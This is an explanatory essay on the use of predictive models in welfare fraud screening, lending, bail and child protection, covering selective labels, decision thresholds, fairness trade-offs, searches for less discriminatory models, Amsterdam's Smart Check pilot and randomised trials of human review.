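Suppose the benefits agency wants to train a new screening model on last year's reviews. Officers reviewed the 5,000 flagged claims and found 1,200 wrong payments. Nobody reviewed the other 95,000. This gap in the data is called selective labels, and it arises when the true outcome, or label, is known only for people who were treated in a certain way.

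Suppose half the claimants are self-employed and half are employees, and the two groups have the same error rate. The people who built the old system believed that the self-employed cheat more, so the system flags them four times as often as employees.

| | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong payments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims flagged and reviewed | 4,000 | 1,000 |
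| Wrong payments found | 960 | 240 |
| Wrong payments missed | 40 | 760 |
| True error rate | 2% | 2% |
| Error rate in the agency's records | 1.9% | 0.5% |

If the agency treats every unreviewed claim as correct, the new model will learn that self-employed claimants are four times as risky as employees. It will mostly flag self-employed people, and next year's reviews will seem to confirm it was right. The 760 undetected errors among employees will enter the training data as correct payments.

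The agency could instead train the model only on the 5,000 reviewed claims. The error rate among those is 24% in both groups, so the model would not learn to treat the self-employed as riskier. But it would learn little about the kinds of claim the old system never flagged. If the old system had flagged only people who had recently moved house, every claim in the data would involve a recent move, and the model could not learn whether moving matters. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model accepts only one type of case and then collects data containing only that type and a single outcome.

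The equal hit rates also hide an unequal burden. Officers put 3,040 correctly paid self-employed claimants through a needless review, but only 760 employees.

Doctors have long known this problem as verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. A diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if only some patients later have the definitive test. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017. It affects the evaluation of a model as much as its training, because the data for testing a new system come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

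Which errors stay hidden depends on which action reveals the truth. A review shows whether a payment was wrong, so the benefits agency can count its 3,800 false positives but not its 800 false negatives. In lending and bail, the lenient action reveals the truth. A bank learns which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* warns that this imbalance may lead decision-makers who use bail algorithms to be too harsh, because they see only the harm that leniency causes.

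Records can mislead even when every outcome is known. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital readmission model that learned to rate patients with asthma as lower risk. Hospitals were more likely to put these patients in intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, patients with asthma might have lost the treatment that reduced their risk.

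### Filling in the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to check some cases at random. Suppose the agency moves 1,000 of its 5,000 reviews from flagged claims to a random sample of the 95,000 unflagged ones. It should expect to find about eight wrong payments, nearly all among employees. Eight errors are enough to show that the agency's records are misleading, but far too few to train a model. They also give only a rough estimate of the errors missed among employees, which could plausibly number anywhere from about 330 to 1,500.

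Random checks take reviews away from flagged claims. At the average hit rate, 1,000 reviews of flagged claims would have found 240 wrong payments, though the agency would miss fewer if it gave up only the reviews of its lowest-scoring flagged claims. Random checks also burden people whom the agency has no reason to suspect, and about 990 of the 1,000 would turn out to have been paid correctly. An agency that already samples claims at random to estimate fraud and error, as Britain's DWP does, could train its system on those reviews with little extra burden on claimants.

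The agency can also choose where to check. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of risks that remains possible when outcomes are missing, and ranks groups of cases by how much a new outcome would narrow that range per unit of cost. In the benefit example, employees would probably come first, because most of the uncertainty is about them.

In lending and bail, a random check means giving a loan to someone who may default or releasing a defendant whom a judge would jail. A bank can limit its losses by making small loans, but a court has no equivalent and must consider the safety of other people.

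Another remedy uses the differences between decision-makers. Suppose claims are assigned to officers at random and each officer decides which to review. A lenient officer reviews 50 of every 1,000 claims and finds 12 wrong payments, while a strict officer reviews 200 and finds 17. If the strict officer reviews every claim the lenient one would have picked plus 150 more, those extra 150 contain five errors. Without ordering any new reviews, the agency has learned that about 3% of the claims only a strict officer would review are wrong.

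This costs less than random checks but needs stronger assumptions. Officers must receive comparable cases and differ in how strict they are rather than in what they look for. The method also gives no information about claims that even the strictest officer leaves unchecked, which here include three of the 20 wrong payments in every 1,000. Automation can remove the differences in strictness that the method depends on if the software applies one threshold everywhere.

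Statisticians can also reweight the cases they have. If officers reviewed one in ten claims of a certain type, each reviewed claim can count as ten. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains when this method can give exact answers. The recorded data must explain how cases were chosen, and every type of case must have had some chance of selection. A fixed threshold breaks the second condition because claims below it are never reviewed. The first fails when, for instance, a judge notices something about a defendant that nobody writes down. In some such cases, researchers can still calculate a range of possible answers.

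Experts can estimate outcomes that will never be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether doctors ever learn if a patient would have recovered. The study uses standard measures of accuracy for patients with a known outcome and experts' estimates for the rest. These estimates can reflect the same mistaken beliefs as the original decisions. Any tool whose target is scored by experts has this risk, including the Australian aged care tool discussed under public investigations.

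### The case against predicting what individuals will do

Wang and colleagues argue that some decisions should not rest on predictions about individuals. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. This definition excludes fixed eligibility rules and models that imitate human graders. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and tested eight of them against seven objections.

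Wang and colleagues' central objection is that a good prediction does not necessarily lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring won't keep her if she is leaving to move to another city. Decisions can also change the outcome. A court may set high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, and the high bail can make reoffending more likely. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem that needs only a prediction. They are replying to Kleinberg and other economists, who had argued that many policy problems do, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a weather forecast.

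They also doubt that anyone can predict people's lives accurately. They cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. A model with two features did almost as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. In medicine, the software company Epic claimed its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an independent study found 0.63. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not, so guessing scores 0.5.

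Other objections concern how people might respond once they know about the system. A proposed American formula would have given donated kidneys to the patients likely to gain the most years of life. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given people with kidney trouble a reason not to look after themselves. This was one reason the formula was rejected.

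The 2023 draft concludes that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to answer every objection before using it. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that it fails "on its own terms", meaning that it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. They apply a stricter standard to governments than to firms, and to decisions that impose burdens, have severe consequences or leave people no alternative. They suggest replacing some predictions with simple published categories or with partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has an equal chance. They accept that a lottery may not suit bail, where equal treatment matters more.

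Their evidence is weaker for some systems than for others. All seven table entries for Velogica, a life insurance tool, rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. They chose the eight systems for their importance and reach, so the results are a better guide to high-stakes systems than to prediction in general. Benefit screening is a borderline case. An officer can check whether a payment is wrong now, before anyone loses money, so the limits of predicting the future matter less, but the objections about proxies and unrepresentative data still apply in full.

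### Judges and algorithms in bail decisions

People make prediction errors too. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the health-care study, describes American criminal justice as inconsistent and often mistaken. Different judges treat similar defendants very differently, and the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. Judges also release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

That last finding comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. The comparison had a selective labels problem, because only released defendants have a chance to commit a crime before trial. The paper dealt with this partly by using the differences between judges. If cases reach judges more or less at random, researchers can start with the defendants a lenient judge released and let the algorithm choose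 which of them to jail, until it is as strict as a tougher judge. The outcome is known for everyone the algorithm leaves free, so researchers can compare their crime rate with that of the defendants the tougher judge released.

In one simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These results depend on assumptions about what people whom judges jailed would have done if released, which nobody could observe. Kleinberg and colleagues also acknowledge that judges may have aims other than preventing the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as preventing violent crime in particular or reducing racial inequality.

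The study is good evidence that judges' decisions leave a lot of room for improvement, and it weakens any argument that simply removing the algorithm would protect defendants. It does not refute Wang and colleagues, who mainly compare systems with what their developers promised, because a system can fall short of those promises and still do less harm than a judge. Courts also have options besides the algorithm and judges acting alone. If two features predict reoffending almost as well as 137, a short published rule might achieve much of the same gain, and defendants could understand and challenge it. A court could also help people get to trial, which may prevent missed appearances without jailing anyone.

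For decisions as severe as detention, it seems right to require developers to prove their case. As part of that proof, they should compare their system with current human decisions and with a simple rule.

### Checks before building

Caetano and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether to use AI for a task at all before asking how. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose questions to help teams discuss and document that decision, based on the idea of validity, which concerns whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions of their own. A benefits agency could begin with these checks, most of which need only past records:

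1. Write down what the agency is trying to prevent, then compare it with the proposed target in a sample of old cases. If most of the "wrong payments" in the sample are clerical slips of a few pounds, a model trained on them will mainly find people with complicated paperwork.
2. Train rough models on two or three defensible targets and compare whom each one selects. A large difference between groups means that the choice of target is a policy decision, and senior officials should make it openly.
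3. Find out why somebody checked each case in the training data, and list the kinds of claim that had no chance of a check. If the list is long, pay for random checks first.
4. Ask what the planned action will do for or to the people selected, and whether it could change the outcome that the model predicts.
5. Test the model against a rule that fits on one page. If the gain in accuracy is small, use the rule.
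6. Look for signs that the problem lies outside the software. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, are wary of cases where characteristics such as ethnic origin influence nearly every piece of data, or where earlier fixes failed because people changed their behaviour in response.

Someone outside the project should judge the answers. Caetano and colleagues learned from risk and compliance staff that organisations tend to underestimate risks when they have discretion. A team that has already promised a working system has a reason to underestimate them.

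## Setting the threshold and looking for a less harmful version

Once an agency has a suitable target and sound data, it still has to set the threshold and decide what happens to people who score above it. It should also find out whether another model could do the same job and harm fewer people.

### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the benefits agency's model gives a claim a probability p of being wrongly paid. If an officer reviews the claim, the chance that the review is needless is 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. If nobody reviews it, the expected harm is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. A review does less harm than no review when:

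p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a needless review causes a claimant 1 unit of harm, and a missed wrong payment causes 4 units because it may grow into a debt. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Suppose also that the agency's 5,000 flagged claims are those that score above 0.2.

The agency then decides to stop each payment while an officer checks the claim. A needless review may now leave someone unable to pay the rent, so its cost rises to 6 and the threshold to 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. If only 200 claims score above 0.6, and 140 of them are wrong, the options compare as follows:

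| Claims reviewed | Needless reviews | Wrong payments missed | Total harm if payments continue | Total harm if payments stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 200 (above 0.6) | 60 | 1,860 | 7,500 | 7,800 |
| 5,000 (above 0.2) | 3,800 | 800 | 7,000 | 26,000 |

If the agency begins to stop payments but keeps the threshold at 0.2, it does more than three times as much harm as it would by reviewing nothing.

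It could build a better model. The improved version described earlier finds the same 1,200 wrong payments with 2,800 needless reviews instead of 3,800, which would reduce the harm from 26,000 to 20,000. Keeping the old model but letting payments continue would reduce it to 7,000. To match that while still stopping payments, a new model would have to find as many wrong payments with only about 630 needless reviews. Raising the threshold to 0.6 also removes most of the harm, but officers would find only 140 of the 2,000 wrong payments.

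A softer action prevents less harm, because an overpayment continues for a few more weeks during the review. If the review prevents 3 units of harm instead of 4, the threshold rises slightly, to 0.25.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) derives the same rule for a lender. If a default costs the lender L and a repaid loan earns it R, the lender makes the most money by approving applicants whose probability of repayment is at least L / (L + R). The paper cites a rule of thumb that three good accounts make up for one default, which gives a threshold of 0.75. The bank in the first section, which refused anyone with a default risk above 10%, was acting as if a default cost nine times what a good loan earns.

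This calculation counts only the lender's losses. If a creditworthy applicant loses as much from a refusal as the lender does, counting her loss lowers the approval threshold under the three-to-one rule from 0.75 to 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. A default can also hurt the borrower, and counting that harm raises the threshold again.

### When groups have different base rates

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 60% of the claims that score 0.6, for example, are wrong. When groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of wrong payments, a system generally cannot have both calibrated scores in every group and equal error rates across groups. Both seem fair to ask for. Calibration in every group makes a score mean the same thing whoever receives it, and equal error rates ensure that a correctly paid claimant in one group is no more likely to face a review than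 one in another.

Suppose a model gives every claim in two groups of 100 a score of either 0.6 or 0.2. The agency reviews the claims that score 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims scoring 0.6 | 50, of which 30 are wrong | 25, of which 15 are wrong |
| Claims scoring 0.2 | 50, of which 10 are wrong | 75, of which 15 are wrong |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60, or 33% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
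| Share of wrong payments missed | 10 of 40, or 25% | 15 of 30, or 50% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but correctly paid people in group A are more than twice as likely to face a review. The agency could equalize the false positive rates by also reviewing about 17 of group B's low-scoring claims. It would then review some people in group B while leaving alone people in group A with the same risk, and it would still miss a larger share of the wrong payments in group B than in group A.

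Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version of this conflict, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related one. Hers follows from an equation that holds for any group, where b is the base rate and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system's flags are always right or it finds no wrong payments.

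Designers should first check that the difference in base rates is real, because selective labels can make one group look riskier than it is. They can then decide which gap matters most by asking who bears the harm. In benefit reviews, false positives burden people who did nothing wrong, so there is a good case for comparing false positive rates. In a programme that offers extra medical care, false negatives matter more, because a missed patient loses more than a patient who gets an unnecessary phone call. Better data can reduce errors in both groups, and a milder action reduces the harm from any remaining gap. Group A has ten more false positives than group B, and those ten cause 60 units of harm in total if payments stop but only 10 if payments continue.

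### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. One might reject 30 creditworthy women and 10 creditworthy men, while the other rejects 20 of each. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and it matters in American discrimination law because of the disparate impact doctrine.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains the three steps of a disparate impact case, which doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate. First, a rejected loan applicant shows that a policy produces a disparity, such as a gap in approval rates between men and women. The lender can then reply that the policy serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative, a different policy that meets the same need with a smaller disparity.

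Applicants have seldom been able to find a less discriminatory alternative themselves. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a 2024 paper, argues that one almost always exists when an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that firms should make reasonable efforts to look for it.

Gillis and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem. Their method searches all linear models (those that add up weighted features) for the one with the smallest disparity. Compared with the lender's current model, the new model must not refuse a larger share of applicants who would repay or approve a larger share of those who would default. The method returns either a model that reduces disparity within these limits or evidence that no linear model can do so on those data.

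They ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two types of original model and three sets of market conditions. They measured disparity as the gap between two groups in the share of good applicants refused. On the data used for the search, they found a less discriminatory model every time. In one case, the gap between people with short and long credit histories fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. On fresh data, the gap shrank in 15 of the 18 audits.

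The evidence that these gains leave the lender no worse off is much weaker. In the paper's results on fresh data, at least one of the two error rates was higher than the original model's in 16 of the 18 audits. Some of the increases were small, but on a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, one alternative approved 62% of the applicants who would default, compared with 34% under the original model. Gillis and colleagues treat an alternative as a reason for the lender to revisit its model, and do not say that the lender should adopt the alternative as it stands. They also warn that a dishonest lender could choose a measure of disparity that makes it look as if no alternative exists.

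Laufer and colleagues examine how much such a search can achieve. They first show that a court cannot rely on measured results alone, because someone who has the data can always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one set of past applicants and has no disparity on another, for instance by memorising them. Such a rule would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore define an alternative by how it can reasonably be expected to perform in future, which requires judgement as well as statistics.

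They then consider the objection that accuracy and equality inevitably conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 60 of 100 in another. A perfect model approves exactly those applicants, so the groups' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the lender's utility is the share of repayers approved minus the share of defaulters approved. The way to remove the disparity that reduces utility least is to refuse 20 repayers in the first group. The model then approves 120 of the 140 repayers and no defaulters, for a utility of 0.857.

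Laufer and colleagues prove that any model scoring at or below this limit has an alternative that is at least as good for the lender and has no disparity. The limit depends on the groups' sizes and base rates. Real models seldom come close to it. The best original model in the 18 audits scored about 0.38 by the same measure. However, the proof assumes that the designer knows who will repay, so it doesn't show that a lender could find the alternative.

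A third result is that deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast on large problems. But with full information about the population, a firm can quickly get as close as it likes to the least discriminatory model, so the difficulty of the search is a poor excuse for missing a large improvement.

Simple searches can find less discriminatory models. Laufer and colleagues retrained models on random samples of the same data, or with different random starting points, and picked the one with the smallest disparity out of 100. On a large income dataset, this reduced the disparity on new data by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points. Utility rose for one type of model and fell for another. On the small German dataset, they found no reliable improvement, and the model they picked turned out to be the best of the 100 no more often than one picked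 at random. They conclude that courts should be careful about punishing a firm for rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory, because a firm that searches honestly will often reject such a model.

Firms differ in how much performance they will give up for a less harmful model. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes some lenders that accept an alternative if its accuracy is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, and others that accept one if it beats an earlier version of their model. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews, found that US lenders do more to prevent discrimination than firms in most other fields, but that their search methods vary widely.

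### The law in the United States in 2026

The legal pressure to search for a less harmful version has weakened. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2026) notes that the regulator had never taken this position in the law's nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision of lenders and was instead looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

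Courts may still read the Act differently from the rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out. The rule also leaves other laws in place. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. *Algorithmic UDAP* suggests also using the law on unfair business practices, under which an injury is weighed against benefits to consumers or competition. A lender that could easily have used a less harmful model would find it hard to argue that the benefits outweigh the injury.

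An organization can look for a less discriminatory model even if the law doesn't require it to. The benefits agency could retrain its model 100 times, discard the versions that find fewer wrong payments, and compare which people the remaining versions would put under review.

### Changing a rule under a limit on harm

A model that treats groups more equally may still leave some individuals worse off than the old model did. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) start from the policy already in use and look for the change that does the most good on average while keeping expected harm below a chosen limit. They measure harm by the upper bound described earlier, which is the worst case consistent with the data.

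Their solution ranks groups by a priority score, the average gain from a change divided by the worst-case harm. In one example, a better treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more on average, but up to 15 in every 100 of its members could be worse off, compared with at most 5 in the second. The first group therefore scores 0.50 / 0.15 = 3.3 and the second 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. If each group has 100 people and a hospital will accept at most five cases of harm, it can switch everyone in the second group to the better treatment and gain 40 extra successes, or switch about 33 people in the first and gain about 17.

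As with the harm penalty, relying on the worst case can deny patients a harmless treatment. In the earlier medical example, treatment 1 has a worst case of 20 cases of harm in every 100 patients. If the limit were 10, only half of patients could have it, and 15 in every 100 would die unnecessarily. Scauda and colleagues also calculate scores under the milder assumption that patients who do well under one treatment are at least as likely as other patients to do well under the alternative. If doctors have good grounds for this assumption, the worst case falls from 20 to 10 and every patient can have the treatment.

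*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a penalty instead of a limit and applies it to a series of decisions. In its example, four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points. Surgery at both points produces the best total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication produces 29 and reduces the share of cases harmed to a quarter.

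Their estimate of harm depends on how closely a person's outcomes under the two treatments are related, which no one can learn from data. Suppose outcomes under each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one treatment is better by 0.5 on average. By their formula, the better treatment harms 36% of patients if the two outcomes are unrelated, but 13% if their correlation is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations. If the recommended rule changes within that range, the data are not enough to choose between the rules.

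Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and their co-authors also give harm and benefit different weights and, according to Scauda and colleagues, choose rules by their worst-case performance. An agency with an existing rule could apply the same caution by changing the rule only where the data support a change. Suppose officers have reviewed 600 flagged claims from students and found only 30 wrong payments. The agency can safely stop flagging such claims, because this would spare 570 people a needless review and miss 30 wrong payments, a net reduction of 450 units of harm at the weights used above. For kinds of claim it has never reviewed, it would first need the random checks described earlier.

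### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to do nearly all of this with a real welfare system and let journalists examine the results. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need an investigation. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it investigated, and avoid bias.

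Amsterdam's safeguards were extensive. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender, age and postal codes. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights and consulted outside experts. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system, an officer would check every flag, and other staff would investigate and decide.

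The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop some features, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city had to choose a definition of fairness. It decided that the number of people wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants, should be the same in every group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the first version of the model by several definitions:

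| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch.

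By the city's chosen measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists gave less weight in the training data to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose applications had needed investigation, and more weight to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. In tests, this removed most of the gap by nationality. It also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not measured. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still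 be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

In 2023, the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications (from April to July according to the city's register, or June to August according to Lighthouse Reports). The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

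Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If 7% was also the true rate, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 meant a real probability of only about 9%. If the scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.56 would imply that a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed case. A threshold of 9% implies that one missed case is as bad as ten needless investigations, which is the opposite of what the city wanted.

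A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but not necessarily removed the reversed bias, which is harder to explain. The bias may have been partly due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% difference would amount to about 26 people, a gap that random variation alone could produce. The pilot was therefore too small to prove or rule out bias against women. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the system was not discriminating.

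Some of the team wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Ending the pilot was reasonable, since the model had achieved neither of its main aims and each false positive could lead to an intrusive investigation. De Zwart suggested that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Someone wrongly flagged would then receive an unnecessary letter, so even a rough model with a low threshold could do more good than harm.

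The decision returned the initial screening to caseworkers, whom the city's own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

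## Human review, override and appeal

Amsterdam's plan relied on an officer to check every flag before an investigation began. Agencies often describe such a person as the main protection against a bad score. An officer can review the result before it becomes a decision, override it, or hear an appeal afterwards. At each stage, the officer needs information that the software did not use, and the authority and time to act on it.

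### Review before the decision

In the benefit-screening example, an officer who sees only the score and the data behind it can do little except agree. Giving her the claimant's bank statements would let her check whether the payment was correct. She should also know that about three in four flags are wrong, or she may take the flag itself as evidence against the claimant.

Suppose the officers are short of time, so they examine four in five flagged claims and confirm the rest without reading them. They would wrongly treat about 760 of the 3,800 correctly paid claimants as overpaid, and each of those decisions would carry an officer's name. Even careful review would not catch the 800 wrong payments the system missed, because no officer looks at them.

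Reviewers may also accept a system's errors because they trust it too much, which researchers call automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced radiologists. Other reviewers defer because they fear the consequences of rejecting a recommendation that later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to question it.

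Some human overseers have no power to change how an algorithm is used. In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

### A randomised trial with a judge

People do not always defer to an algorithm's recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses criminal history and age to score an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.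 Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family.

The interim data cover 1,891 people. The judge released 705 of 943 on a signature without the PSA and 705 of 948 with it, about three quarters in both groups. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations:

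| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge accepted a signature | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA recommended a signature, judge set cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The judge therefore moved slightly towards the recommendations after seeing them. To find out whether the decisions also became more accurate, the researchers had to deal with selective labels. A false positive would be imposing cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature, and nobody can observe what that person would have done.

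Random assignment gets round the problem. The share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature should be about the same in both groups. If the judge releases more of those people in one group, the judge must be setting needless bail for fewer of them. Let TN be the share of all cases in which the judge releases someone who then commits no new crime, and FP the share in which the judge sets needless bail. Then:

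FP (PSA shown) − FP (PSA withheld) = TN (PSA withheld) − TN (PSA shown)

The difference in false positives between the two groups can be calculated from observable cases, even though the false positives themselves can't be counted. In the figures from Imai and colleagues, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) were released on a signature and committed no new crime (TN) without the PSA, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with it, so the PSA reduced needless bail by about 0.7 percentage points. The share of people who were released on a signature and committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, these improvements come to less than 2 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the data are consistent with a moderate benefit, a moderate harm or no effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined estimate on slightly updated data and found no significant effect either.

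The researchers also estimated that following the PSA in every case would have led the court to set needless cash bail more often, because the PSA recommended bail in 36% of cases and the judge set it in about 25%. They gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. These results are as much evidence against the formula's threshold as against the scores, and a more lenient formula might have done better.

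The trial involved one judge in one county, but its result is typical. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on risk scores in criminal courts and concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

### A trial in child protection

A larger trial in a Colorado county had a more encouraging result. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and chose about 30%. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) randomly selected households for which the teams could see a score from 1 to 20. The score predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and left out the current allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. The workers consulted the score in at least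 73% of cases and were free to ignore it.

The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. To measure harm, Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time). Injury admissions fell by 21% (p = 0.068). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not the method of combining them. They detected no change in new reports to the agency or in removals to foster care. The evidence of a benefit is therefore moderate, though it has the advantage of coming from hospital records, which the agency does not produce.

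Teams that saw the score did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. But the children they decided not to visit came to less harm afterwards than those whom teams without the score decided not to visit. Meeting notes show that teams with the score talked a little more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and let them focus on the new allegation.

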